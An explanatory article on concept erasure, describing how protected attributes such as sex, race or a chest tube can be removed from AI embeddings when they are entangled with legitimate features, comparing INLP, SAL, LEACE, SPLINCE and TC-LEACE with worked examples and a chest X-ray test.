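# Removing protected attributes from AI representations when they are entangled with legitimate features

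## How protected attributes get into representations, and what entanglement means

Concept erasure is a set of machine-learning techniques for removing a chosen attribute, such as a person's sex or race, from the numbers an AI system uses to represent that person. Its users want to prevent hiring, lending or diagnostic systems from treating people differently because of the attribute, and to prevent recipients of the data from inferring it without permission. Removal is harder when the attribute is related to other information in the record, as it usually is. In many populations, sex and race correlate with qualifications, diagnoses and other facts that a decision-maker may lawfully use, so the same numbers encode both the attribute and those facts.

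### Representations, readers and probes

A representation, or embedding, is the list of numbers (a vector) into which a model turns an input such as a résumé or an X-ray. RAD-DINO, a model trained on chest radiographs, turns each image into 768 unlabelled numbers. *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* (Glocker, Jones and colleagues, 2023) describes how a neural network builds such numbers through successive layers of computation, and why nobody can inspect them and identify the entry for, say, race. Organisations use representations because one large general model can compute them once, leaving the remaining work to small models that need little compute.

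Those small models are readers: a reader is any model trained on a representation. Training one requires a set of people for whom somebody already knows the answer, for instance whether the patient had pneumonia. The simplest reader is linear. It multiplies each number in the representation by a weight and adds up the products,

s = a₁e₁ + a₂e₂ + … + a_d e_d + b,

and a high total s counts as a yes. Training means adjusting the weights until the totals fit the known answers, while the large model that produced the representation stays frozen. A nonlinear reader, usually a small neural network known as a multilayer perceptron (MLP), puts one or more extra layers between the numbers and the answer. It can therefore pick up patterns that no weighted sum expresses, such as an attribute that is present when two numbers are both high or both low, and absent otherwise.

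A probe is a model trained to predict the attribute from a representation, to test whether the representation contains it. *FairSplit* (2026), which proposes a way to divide a representation into a fair part and a sensitive part, uses a typical set-up. It fits a linear probe and an MLP probe with two layers of 256 units on one set of embeddings, then scores both on another. Scoring on a separate set matters because a probe can memorise the people it was trained on. To avoid this problem, *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (Askari and Golnari, 2026) split 15,000 X-ray patients into five parts and scored each part with a probe trained on the other four.

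The usual score for a probe is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe gives a higher score to a randomly chosen person who has the attribute than to a randomly chosen person who lacks it, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. A probe can get high raw accuracy by always predicting the larger group, but that does not raise its AUROC.

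A result from medical imaging made many people take the problem seriously. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, trained models to predict patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, a task radiologists had generally assumed was impossible. The models reached AUROCs between 0.91 and 0.99 on data from other hospitals as well as their own. Representations that were not trained to predict race also contain it. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, fitted linear probes to frozen embeddings of X-rays from about 60,000 patients and reached AUROCs of 0.942 for sex and 0.83 for race (Black or White) on average.

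A successful probe shows that embeddings contain information about an attribute, but a classifier trained to diagnose disease from the same embeddings may not use it. To test this, Kim and colleagues subtracted from each embedding whatever a linear model could predict from the attribute, then retrained the diagnostic classifier. Removing the linear signal for sex lowered diagnostic AUROC by less than 0.001. Heart failure (0.774) was harder to predict from the embeddings than sex, but removing its linear signal lowered diagnostic AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 patient characteristics they tested.

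### Why deleting the column fails

A protected attribute is a trait on which the law restricts unequal treatment. *Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a course text for Stanford's MSE 125, lists race, colour, religion, sex, national origin, age and disability for the United States, and notes that the list varies by statute. Deleting the trait's column from the data before training is the obvious way to keep the trait out of a decision, but few researchers trust this method, which they call fairness through unawareness.

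A model can reconstruct a protected attribute from other inputs. Sometimes a single input is enough. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (2021) points out that first names correlate strongly with gender and ethnicity. More often, many inputs each carry a little information about the attribute. In *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook *Fairness and Machine Learning*, Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan use the example of visits to Pinterest, which had a small correlation with being female in the United States. One visit is very weak evidence of a person's gender, but a model can learn a good deal by combining many similar signals from a browsing history.

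Many weak predictors of a protected attribute can combine into a strong one. Suppose a feature has the same bell-shaped spread among men and women, with averages a fifth of a standard deviation apart. Alone, it predicts sex with an AUROC of about 0.56. The sum of a hundred such features, independent of one another within each sex, has an AUROC of about 0.92, because the gap between the averages grows a hundredfold while the spread grows only tenfold. No single feature stands out as a proxy for sex, and deleting any one of them changes almost nothing. If the original model used the sex column, a model retrained without it can recover the same information from the other features and compute essentially the same function.

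Text contains many hints of this kind. Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, left out the gender column, and turned the résumés, essays, transcripts and letters into roughly a thousand numbers per applicant. A linear classifier predicted gender from these numbers with an AUROC of 0.996, which is unsurprising because the letters still contained words like "she". After they neutralised overt cues such as names and pronouns, the AUROC was still 0.812. Faramarzi Lighvan and Houthuys (2026), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Gender Bias in Pre-trained Embeddings for ML-based Recruitment*, ran a similar test on synthetic CVs with nine embedding models. Their MLP identified gender correctly in 97% to 99.5% of cases from the original biographies and in 74.5% to 80.2% after scrubbing,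 compared with 50% for guessing.

Isley and colleagues also worked out what this does to decisions when the past judgements used for training are themselves biased. They took the admissions officers' real scores, on a scale from 4 to 20, and artificially raised men's by b points on average while lowering women's by the same amount. They then compared the model's scores for male-presenting and female-presenting versions of the same application. In their derivation the gap between the two versions is

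baseline gap + 2b × (change in the predicted probability that the applicant is male).

The baseline is the model's gap when it is trained on the unaltered scores. The last factor measures how strongly the representation encodes gender. It was 0.912, so the model reproduced about nine tenths of the injected bias without receiving the gender column. At b = 2.5, the share of women among the top fifth of applicants fell to almost zero. The bias was synthetic, but the mechanism requires only skewed labels and a representation from which gender is easy to infer.

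Deleting more columns may not remove a protected attribute, because other features can stand in for it. Such features are called proxies, though *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) documents disagreement about which features qualify. Cofone (2019), in *Algorithmic Discrimination Is an Information Problem*, describes how Amazon found that an experimental hiring tool disadvantaged women and made it ignore words that denoted gender. The tool still inferred gender from other words in the résumés. Cofone calls the general difficulty an "endless line of proxies". Blocking every feature with some correlation to sex or race would eventually leave nothing to base a decision on.

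### Entanglement and the certificate example

Cofone's other objection to blocking, which is more serious for concept erasure, is that a feature that predicts a protected attribute may also be a good reason for a decision. In some societies education predicts race, and it also predicts how well someone will do a job. Information like this that a decision-maker may lawfully use for the task is called a legitimate feature. In this literature, the protected attribute is commonly written as Z and the legitimate feature as W.

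Entanglement is statistical dependence between Z and W, so that the same numbers in the representation encode both. Glocker and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks, sorting objects by colour and sorting them by shape. If colour depends on one number and shape on another, the tasks are unrelated. If both tasks use the same two numbers but weight them differently, a probe for shape succeeds even though shape is useless for telling colours apart. In the hard case, most of the blue objects are crosses and most of the orange ones are circles, so solving one task largely solves the other, and no choice of weights separates them.

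In a simple hiring example of the hard case, a job requires a certificate that 300 of the 500 male applicants and 150 of the 500 female applicants hold.

| | Hold the certificate | Do not hold it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 300 | 200 | 500 |
| Women | 150 | 350 | 500 |

Take somebody who knows whether each applicant has the certificate and knows nothing else about them. Two thirds of the 450 holders are men, and nearly two thirds of the 550 others are women, so the sensible guess is "man" for a holder and "woman" for everyone else. To get the AUROC, pair a random man with a random woman:

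- The man alone holds the certificate in 0.6 × 0.7 = 42% of pairs, and the guess ranks them correctly.
- Both or neither hold it in 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 46% of pairs, which are ties and count half.
- The woman alone holds it in 0.4 × 0.3 = 12% of pairs, and the guess gets them backwards.

The AUROC is 0.42 + 0.23 = 0.65. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for a yes-or-no feature. The AUROC from W alone is ½ + |β|/2, where β is the difference between the two groups' rates of having the feature. Here β is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3, so the rule also gives 0.65.

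Therefore, if a reader can recover the certificate from a representation, they can also predict sex at 0.65 or better, however carefully an engineer has cleaned the rest. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) use the term fundamental leakage for the equivalent quantity, which is what a task's intended output discloses about a person and any representation that delivers that output must also disclose. Most representations reveal well above this minimum. For example, a man and a woman who both hold the certificate may still differ in their hobbies, career gaps or prose. Conditional leakage is what a representation reveals about the attribute among people who share the same legitimate feature, and nothing about the job requires it.

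The share of information about a protected attribute that comes through the legitimate feature varies greatly between applications. In the X-ray work by Gichoya and colleagues, models given only the diagnostic labels scored 0.61 or less at predicting race, while image models scored above 0.9 even among patients whose scans showed no disease. The diagnosis therefore accounts for very little of what an X-ray reveals about race. The hospital radiographs studied by He and colleagues are at the other extreme. The sensitive attribute was a chest tube, which reveals past treatment, and the legitimate feature was a collapsed lung, which appeared in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. By their formula, the diagnosis alone predicts the tube at about 0.89.

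Choosing W requires a judgement that cannot be derived from the arithmetic. The certificate counts as legitimate in this example because the job is assumed to require it. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan warn in *Classification* that an ill-intentioned employer could set an excessive educational requirement because one group meets it less often, and an analyst who then compared only applicants with equal education would find nothing wrong.

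### The legal terms and the four views

US law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, as when an employer adds points for being male. Disparate impact means using a neutral practice that harms one group more than another without adequate justification. The certificate rule admits 60% of the men and 30% of the women, so its lawfulness would depend on whether the job really needs the certificate. Cofone sees a paradox for model builders, who seem to have to ignore the attribute to avoid disparate treatment but must consider it to avoid disparate impact.

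The nearest European counterparts are direct and indirect discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected attribute, and an employer can defend it only on narrow grounds. Indirect discrimination means applying a neutral rule that puts one group at a particular disadvantage. An employer can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim.

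People disagree about what to do with a representation like the one in the certificate example. Some would remove the attribute altogether, with a mathematical guarantee that it cannot be recovered. That guarantee is usually linear guardedness, which covers only linear classifiers. Others would remove only what the representation reveals about sex beyond the certificate, and accept the 0.65 as a consequence of using a lawful requirement. A third group would leave the attribute in and test the resulting decisions. The most sceptical view is that an eraser cannot separate the attribute at all, because being a woman or being Black in a given society consists partly of the schooling, work and treatment that the other features record.

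## The view that the attribute can be removed with a guarantee

Supporters of full removal want to guarantee that no model of a specified kind can recover the protected attribute from a representation. They usually limit the guarantee to linear models, because they can prove it for these. They argue that this is useful in practice because many real decisions come from a linear model applied to a frozen representation.

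### From a gender direction to spectral removal

Linear erasure began with word vectors, which represent single words. In 2016, Bolukbasi and colleagues proposed that gender lies along a few directions in the space of these vectors. They took the differences between the vectors for pairs such as "he" and "she", found the main direction of those differences, and removed the component along it from the vectors of words that should be gender-neutral.

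A few hand-picked pairs miss a lot. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, removed ten such directions from a set of word vectors, and a linear classifier could still sort words into male-biased and female-biased with 80.7% accuracy. Their own method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), learns the directions from data. It trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, takes the classifier's weights w, and replaces every representation e with

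e − (w·e / w·w) w.

This deletes the part of e that lies along w, so the classifier gives everybody the same score. INLP then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats until no classifier does better than always guessing the larger group. Accuracy on word vectors fell to 54.4% after ten rounds and 49.3% after 35, although a small neural network still reached 85.0%.

Each round of INLP deletes at least one dimension, and it can need hundreds of rounds. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) explained part of why INLP deletes more than it needs to. The paper treats erasure as a game in which one player chooses a linear predictor of the attribute and the other deletes up to a fixed number of directions to make the best predictor as bad as possible. Its algorithm for classification is RLACE. For linear regression, the game has an exact solution,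 which is to delete the direction given by the covariance between the representation and the attribute. INLP deletes the direction given by the best predictor's weights, which is usually different.

Spectral attribute removal (SAL), which Shao, Ziser and Cohen (2022) introduced in *Gold Doesn't Always Glitter*, also uses covariance. It decomposes the matrix of covariances between the representation and the attribute, and deletes the directions that covary most. With a yes-or-no attribute there is only one such direction, which for gender is the line between the average representations of women and men. Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022), in *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, derived the same projection from the averages. They found that a single projection hid the attribute about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the words' nearest neighbours less.

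### Linear guardedness

*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) proved why covariance is the right target. It defines a representation as linearly guarding Z if, for every convex loss, no linear reader has a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, which gives everybody the same prediction. A loss is the penalty for a wrong prediction. In a convex loss the penalty curve bends upwards, so replacing the predictions for people with the same Z with their average never increases the average penalty. Squared error and the log loss used in logistic regression are both convex.

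A representation is linearly guarded exactly when its average is the same in every group, and one direction of the proof follows from the convexity of the loss. Within each group, a reader's expected loss is at least what it would be if everyone in the group got the group's average score. A linear reader's average score for a group is its score for the group's average representation. So if men and women have the same average representation, both groups get the same average score, and the reader cannot do better than a constant guess.

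For the other direction, suppose the averages differ and consider logistic regression. Start from the constant guess p, the share of men, with every weight at zero. As the weight on the i-th number grows from zero, the expected loss falls at a rate equal to

Cov(eᵢ, Z) = p(1 − p) × (men's average of eᵢ − women's average of eᵢ).

If this is not zero, a small weight with the same sign improves on the constant guess, so the representation is not guarded. The formula also shows that the covariance is zero exactly when the averages are equal. In the certificate example, a number that is 1 for people with the certificate and 0 for everyone else would average 0.6 for men and 0.3 for women, giving a covariance of 0.25 × 0.3 = 0.075. Any eraser that achieves linear guardedness must change that number.

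A further equivalent condition is that every linear score has the same average in each group. Belrose and colleagues call this statistical parity, a term that more often means equal acceptance rates. Equal average scores do not ensure equal acceptance rates once an employer applies a cut-off.

### How LEACE works

Many transformations make the group averages equal, including one that sets every number to zero. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, is the one that changes the representation least. Among all erasers that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, it has the smallest mean squared distance between the old and new representations. The formula, in the notation of He and colleagues, is

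r(e) = e − Σ^½ P Σ^−½ (e − μ).

Here μ is the average representation and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how each pair of numbers varies together. The formula amounts to three steps:

1. Whiten. Subtract μ and multiply by Σ^−½, so that the numbers are uncorrelated and vary equally in every direction.
2. Project. Delete the direction that separates the whitened group averages. P is the matrix that picks out this direction.
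3. Unwhiten. Multiply by Σ^½ and add μ back, which restores the original scale and correlations as far as possible.

An attribute with k categories costs at most k − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no attribute costs one.

Belrose and colleagues give an example with four data points, which can stand for applicants. Each has two numbers, the first of which is unrelated to sex. The second equals the first plus 1 for men and the first minus 1 for women.

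| Applicant | Original | Whitened | Direction deleted | Unwhitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (man) | (1, 2) | (0.45, 1.34) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| B (woman) | (1, 0) | (1.34, −0.45) | (0.89, 0.45) | (1, 1) |
| C (man) | (−1, 0) | (−1.34, 0.45) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |
| D (woman) | (−1, −2) | (−0.45, −1.34) | (−0.89, −0.45) | (−1, −1) |

Whitening moves the men's average from (0, 1) to (−0.45, 0.89) and the women's from (0, −1) to (0.45, −0.89). Deleting the direction between these averages then moves both to (0, 0) and makes A indistinguishable from B, and C from D.

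LEACE replaces the second number with a copy of the first, which makes the groups' averages equal with a mean squared change of 1. SAL sets the second number, which holds the information about sex, to zero. This also makes the averages equal, but the mean squared change is 2. LEACE changes less because the second number contained the first as well as sex, and whitening lets LEACE keep that part. In this example the two groups become identical in every respect, but LEACE ordinarily equalises only their averages.

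LEACE can do much less damage than SAL in a real network. Belrose and colleagues erased part-of-speech information (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models and measured how well the models still predicted text. For the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model, the loss rose from 0.66 bits per byte to 1.84 with LEACE and 3.26 with SAL. Deleting the same number of random directions left it at 0.66. Some of the rise comes from losing grammatical information, but the extra rise with SAL comes from damage to other information.

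### The case for relying on it

Supporters of linear erasure argue that a linear guarantee suits the way organisations build classifiers. In a typical neural classifier, an encoder produces the representation and a final linear layer turns it into a decision. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues proposed freezing the encoder, erasing the attribute from its output, and retraining only the final layer. They argued that this layer cannot use the attribute because it receives only representations with the attribute erased. Many organisations have to leave the encoder unchanged anyway. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) note in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* that fixed representations remain in wide use because retraining a whole model may cost too much, or its parameters may be inaccessible.

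The main alternative when this work began was adversarial training, which trains an encoder to prevent a particular classifier from detecting the attribute. Elazar and Goldberg had shown that a newly trained classifier of the same design could often detect it anyway. A proof about all linear classifiers also covers those that nobody has trained yet, which matters when an organisation shares its representations with others.

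LEACE also takes little compute, because its formula needs only averages and covariances, which a program can accumulate in one pass through the data. Fitting it requires data from people whose sex is known, but it can then be applied to a new applicant whose sex is unknown. When the attribute is known for everybody, subtracting the part of each representation that the attribute predicts is an even smaller edit. Kim and colleagues did this in their X-ray study.

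The usual test uses about 400,000 web biographies, each labelled with the subject's gender and one of 28 professions. Researchers compare how often a classifier correctly recognises, for example, female and male surgeons, and combine the gaps across professions into one figure. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues applied 300 rounds of INLP to representations from the language model BERT, which reduced the gap from 0.184 to 0.095 and accuracy from 80.9% to 75.2%. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to reduce the gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell less, from 79.3% to 77.3%.

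However, when they refitted the profession classifier on the erased representations, accuracy recovered to 78.1% and the gap widened again to 0.158. The representations had not changed, so linear guardedness held both before and after refitting. Linear guardedness concerns men and women across the whole data set, whereas the gap compares men and women within a profession, so the gap can be large even when guardedness holds.

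The guarantee also depends on the sample. He and colleagues point out that LEACE estimates its averages from the fitting data, so the groups' averages may still differ among new people. A custodian can't find out whether they do by testing an eraser on the fitting data, because a fully fitted logistic probe must give everyone in that data the same score and get an AUROC of exactly 0.5.

### From representations to decisions

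An erased representation is an input to a classifier, and the people affected care about the classifier's decisions. The final step in making those decisions, applying a cut-off or picking the highest score, is not linear. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell, 2022) studies whether the decisions can reveal an attribute that was erased from the representation. Log-linear models are the standard linear classifiers, logistic regression and its multiclass version, which turn weighted sums into probabilities.

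Their result for yes-or-no decisions is favourable. If linear classifiers with a cut-off can learn almost nothing about sex from the representation, then an observer can learn almost nothing about sex from the decisions of any such classifier. This is because guessing sex from a decision means applying a second cut-off to the result of the first, and the combination is itself a linear classifier with a cut-off. They also derived a bound on unequal treatment when the groups are the same size. If no linear classifier guesses sex correctly more than 52% of the time, the shares of men and women that a linear classifier accepts differ by at most four percentage points.

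The assumption is about accuracy after a cut-off, which equal averages do not guarantee. For example, if two men are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1) and two women are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), both groups average (0, 0), so LEACE would leave the data unchanged. An employer who adds the two numbers and accepts any total above 1 would accept half the men and none of the women. Anyone relying on the result for yes-or-no decisions therefore has to check that the averages match and also measure how accurately linear classifiers predict the attribute.

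This worry may be small on real text. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell applied RLACE to the biographies, after which linear classifiers predicted gender at most 2% better than always choosing the larger group. They then trained classifiers to separate 15 random pairs of professions, and the predicted professions revealed little about gender.

With more than two possible outcomes, the protection can fail completely. Take the same four people and a classifier that assigns each applicant to one of four jobs by computing a linear score for each job and choosing the highest. It can assign each person to a different job:

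| Job | Score | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | x + y | man at (1, 1) |
| 2 | −x + y | woman at (−1, 1) |
| 3 | −x − y | man at (−1, −1) |
| 4 | x − y | woman at (1, −1) |

Every score has the same average for men and women, yet the applicant's sex can be inferred from the job with certainty. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell proved that such a classifier exists whenever straight boundaries divide the space into regions that each contain only one group. In the biographies, they found classifiers with four to eight outcomes that recovered gender almost perfectly after RLACE. They had trained those classifiers to reveal gender, so the experiment does not measure how much an ordinary 28-profession classifier would leak. But it does refute the earlier argument that a linear final layer cannot use information that a linear eraser has removed.

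### The loss of task information

A different objection is that erasers remove useful information along with the attribute. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, raised this objection against methods such as INLP that use a trained classifier to locate the attribute. They began with conditions that should suit such a method, in which the representation splits cleanly into numbers about the attribute and numbers about the task, and the attribute numbers alone identify everyone's group without error. A classifier for the attribute would then not need the task numbers.

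A classifier trained to predict the protected attribute may use task features even when it doesn't need them. This has been proved for max-margin classifiers, which place the boundary as far as possible from the nearest cases on either side. If the task features also help separate those cases, giving them some weight widens the margin. INLP then deletes a direction that is partly about the task. Later rounds cannot undo the damage, and enough rounds can delete everything.

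To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did not use the attribute, so a good erasure method would have left their accuracy unchanged. They then varied how often the task label and the attribute agreed in the data given to INLP. In one data set, the task was to spot contradictions between sentences, and the attribute was the presence of words such as "never". INLP eventually reduced the classifier to guessing whenever the task label and the attribute were correlated at all. In two sets of tweets, with the author's gender or race as the attribute, accuracy fell below 60%. Stopping INLP early did not solve the problem. In a synthetic data set where the task label and the attribute agreed 80% of the time, by the time accuracy began to drop, the classifier depended on the attribute more than it had at the start.

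INLP has a similar fault with the four applicants A to D. A linear classifier can separate the men from the women perfectly by subtracting the first number from the second. The first number alone is no help in predicting sex, but subtracting it cancels the irrelevant part of the second. INLP deletes the direction this classifier uses, which leaves the men's average at (0.5, 0.5) and the women's at (−0.5, −0.5). It therefore needs a second round, which sets all four applicants to (0, 0). LEACE makes the averages equal and keeps the first number intact.

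Kumar and colleagues' proof does not apply to LEACE, which trains no classifier. But their objection is still relevant, because the difference between the group averages can partly reflect information about the task. If men hold a certificate more often, the average man and the average woman differ in the numbers that record certificates, and LEACE deletes some of that difference. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025), in *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, found that LEACE and SAL removed a significant part of the covariance with the task label as the label's correlation with the attribute grew.

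Their reply to the objection is SPLINCE, an eraser P that satisfies two conditions,

P Cov(e, Z) = 0 and P Cov(e, Y) = Cov(e, Y),

where Y is the task label. The first condition is linear guardedness. The second keeps the representation's covariance with the task exactly as it was. Among the erasers that meet both, SPLINCE changes the representation least. It exists only if the task and the attribute do not covary with the representation along the same direction, since no matrix can both delete a direction and preserve it. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) derives the conditions for LEACE and SPLINCE as special cases of a broader framework for describing concepts in networks.

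Holstege and colleagues also proved that SPLINCE has no advantage over SAL or LEACE if an organisation retrains a linear reader from scratch after the erasure, without regularisation (a penalty on large weights), because all three lead to exactly the same predictions. The three methods delete the same direction and differ only in where they put what is left. An invertible linear map therefore turns the output of any one into the output of any other, and a retrained reader can absorb that map into its weights.

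Suppose applicants A to D have job ratings of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. Each applicant's rating equals the average of their two original numbers, so a linear reader could learn to use that average. The covariance between the original numbers and the rating is (1, 1.5).

| Eraser | A and B become | Mean squared change | Covariance with rating | Old reader's rating for A and B | Retrained reader's rating for A and B |
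|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAL | (1, 0) | 2 | (1, 0) | 0.5 | 1 |
| LEACE | (1, 1) | 1 | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| SPLINCE | (1, 1.5) | 1.25 | (1, 1.5) | 1.25 | 1 |

C and D get the same values with the signs reversed. Every eraser keeps the first number and replaces the second with a multiple of it. A retrained reader then predicts 1 for both A and B, whichever eraser was used, so the half-point by which each differs from 1 is lost. SPLINCE preserves the covariance with the rating but does not restore that information.

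The choice of eraser does matter if the reader has a penalty on large weights, because a signal stored in larger numbers needs smaller weights. Holstege and colleagues tested this case by identifying professors in the biographies and detecting toxic comments in three languages. They trained on data in which the task's labels were correlated with gender or language, and tested on data in which they were not. The stronger the correlation in training, the more SPLINCE outperformed LEACE and SAL, both overall and for the worst-served group.

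The choice of eraser also matters when nobody retrains the reader, as is usual with large language models. In the same work, Holstege and colleagues tried to stop Llama models from associating "plumber" with "he" while keeping the factual difference between "waiter" and "waitress". They measured the factor by which the odds of "he" over "she" grew with each unit of stereotype and each unit of fact. For Llama 3 8B, all three erasers cut the stereotype factor from 3.98 to between 0.82 and 0.88. The factual factor fell from 19.02 to 3.50 with SAL, 7.68 with LEACE and 13.43 with SPLINCE.

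SPLINCE can also overshoot. In Llama 2 13B it raised the factual factor, which it was meant to preserve, from 20.2 to 33.24. In the table above, the old reader is most accurate after LEACE, because SPLINCE pushes the reader's predictions too far apart. Holstege and colleagues acknowledge that they have no theory of when preserving the covariance works better than LEACE, and that SPLINCE sometimes fails in a network's middle layers.

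Supporters of linear erasure mostly have in mind a new linear reader trained on a frozen representation. For that use, how much task information is lost therefore depends mainly on the direction deleted. Equal group averages require deleting that direction, whichever of these erasers an organisation chooses. To keep more of the task information, the organisation would have to require something other than equal averages across the whole population, such as equal averages among people with the same legitimate feature. These two requirements conflict when the feature and the attribute are associated, as He and colleagues proved.

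## The view that only information beyond the legitimate feature should go

Some researchers conclude from this conflict that linear erasure has the wrong target, and would remove only the conditional leakage, which is whatever the representation reveals about sex among people with the same certificate status. An employer who may lawfully know who holds the certificate can already use it to guess sex with an AUROC of 0.65, so these researchers see no point in damaging the representation to hide what the employer can work out anyway.

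He and colleagues argue for this mainly on grounds of privacy. Their example is a hospital that shares X-ray embeddings so that others can train a diagnostic model. Anyone who learns a patient's diagnosis can guess at traits that usually go with it, but the guess rests on a statistic about patients in general. Differential privacy, a widely used mathematical definition of privacy, also permits such inferences. The position also appeals to people who worry about discrimination, because it allows a man and a woman with the same qualification to get the same score.

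### Why equal averages produce unequal scores

Suppose an employer computes a linear suitability score from a representation after LEACE has made the averages for men and women equal. Write m for the average score of people without the certificate, and d for the extra points that holders score on average, with separate values for men and women. Since 60% of the men and 30% of the women hold the certificate, the average score is m_men + 0.6 d_men for men and m_women + 0.3 d_women for women. Linear guardedness makes these two averages equal, so

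m_men − m_women = 0.3 d_women − 0.6 d_men.

If the certificate adds 10 points in both groups, the right-hand side is 3 − 6 = −3. On average, men must therefore score 3 points below women with the same certificate status.

| | Women without | Men without | Women with | Men with | All women | All men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal scores for equal certificates | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Equal averages for men and women | 0 | −3 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

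A score could instead be the same for men and women without the certificate. The certificate would then have to add twice as many points for women as for men, so the gap would reappear among people who have it.

He and colleagues proved that no linear score can avoid this when the feature and the attribute are associated. Suppose a score's average depends only on certificate status. The men's average then exceeds the women's by β times the amount a certificate adds to the average score, where β is the 0.3 difference between the groups' rates of holding one. Linear guardedness requires this gap to be zero. Since β is not zero, the certificate must add nothing, and the score is useless for telling holders from non-holders. The proof uses only the group averages, so it also applies to SPLINCE, which preserves the representation's covariance with the task. A parallel proof covers nonlinear scores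 when the representation is fully independent of sex.

The offset also makes the score less accurate at recognising holders. The average gap between a male holder and a female non-holder shrinks from 10 points to 7, while the gap between a female holder and a male non-holder grows to 13. If holders and non-holders are paired at random, 42% of pairs are of the first kind and only 12% of the second, because most holders are men and most non-holders are women. If scores within each of the four groups are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10, the AUROC for recognising holders falls from 0.76 to 0.74. The loss grows with the association, and as β approaches 1, a male holder becomes almost indistinguishable from a female non-holder.

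Equalizing the averages for men and women can also remove too little gender information. LEACE deletes a single direction, the one that separates the average man from the average woman. If male and female holders differ mostly in their hobbies, while male and female non-holders differ mostly in their career gaps, deleting one direction cannot remove both differences.

A representation that is fully independent of sex can still expose it when combined with other information. Suppose half the men and half the women hold the certificate, and the representation is a single number: 1 for male holders and female non-holders, and 0 for everyone else. The number alone reveals nothing about sex, but anyone who also knows an applicant's certificate status can infer their sex with certainty.

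### Erasing within each level of the feature

Task-conditional LEACE, or TC-LEACE, is He and colleagues' alternative. It looks for differences between men and women separately among people with the certificate and people without it:

1. Compute the covariance between the representation and sex among the holders, and again among the non-holders.
2. Whiten the representation, as LEACE does, and delete both of the resulting directions.
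3. Restore the original scale and correlations as far as possible.

Afterwards, male and female holders have the same average representation, and so do male and female non-holders. This removes at most two dimensions, compared with one for LEACE. Among erasers that multiply by a matrix and add a constant, TC-LEACE makes these averages equal with the smallest mean squared change to the representations.

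Fitting TC-LEACE requires data on people whose sex and certificate status are both known. The resulting eraser is a single formula that a custodian can apply to a new applicant without knowing either. An earlier design, made for transmitting data, fitted a separate LEACE eraser for each value of the task label, so it had to predict the label of every new case to choose which eraser to apply.

TC-LEACE deliberately leaves the association between sex and the certificate. After erasure, the covariance between the representation and sex is

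Cov(e, Z) = (ρ₁ − ρ₀) × Cov(e, W),

where ρ₁ is the share of men among holders (300 of 450) and ρ₀ is their share among non-holders (200 of 550). For a number that simply records the certificate, the formula gives 0.303 × 0.2475 = 0.075. This is the covariance the number had at the start, and it is exactly what LEACE has to eliminate. TC-LEACE leaves the number unchanged, because men and women with the same certificate status already have the same value.

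A linear classifier can therefore still use the certificate information in the erased representation to predict sex. Nonlinear differences between men and women with the same certificate status may also remain, because TC-LEACE, like LEACE, equalises only averages.

The choice between the two erasers resembles an older choice between two definitions of a fair classifier. Demographic parity requires the same rate of favourable decisions in every group, while equalised odds requires the same rate across groups among people with the same true outcome. LEACE enforces a linear version of demographic parity on the representation, and TC-LEACE enforces a linear version of equalised odds.

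### The chest X-ray test

He and colleagues tested both erasers on embeddings that RAD-DINO produced from 19,237 chest X-rays from Dunedin Hospital in New Zealand. The authorised task was to detect pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, which appeared in 3,196 images. The attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. Tubes appeared in 1,423 images, and 1,253 of those also showed a pneumothorax. The presence of a tube counts as health information under European and US privacy rules, but it is not a classic protected trait such as race or sex.

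They fitted each eraser on one set of patients, trained models called attackers to predict the tube from the erased embeddings of a second set, and measured the results on a third. In the conditional test, the attackers also received the true diagnosis, and the score counted only comparisons between patients with the same diagnosis.

| AUROC | Before erasure | After LEACE | After TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
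| Detecting pneumothorax, linear reader | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Detecting pneumothorax, MLP | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Predicting the tube from the embedding alone | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Predicting the tube among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

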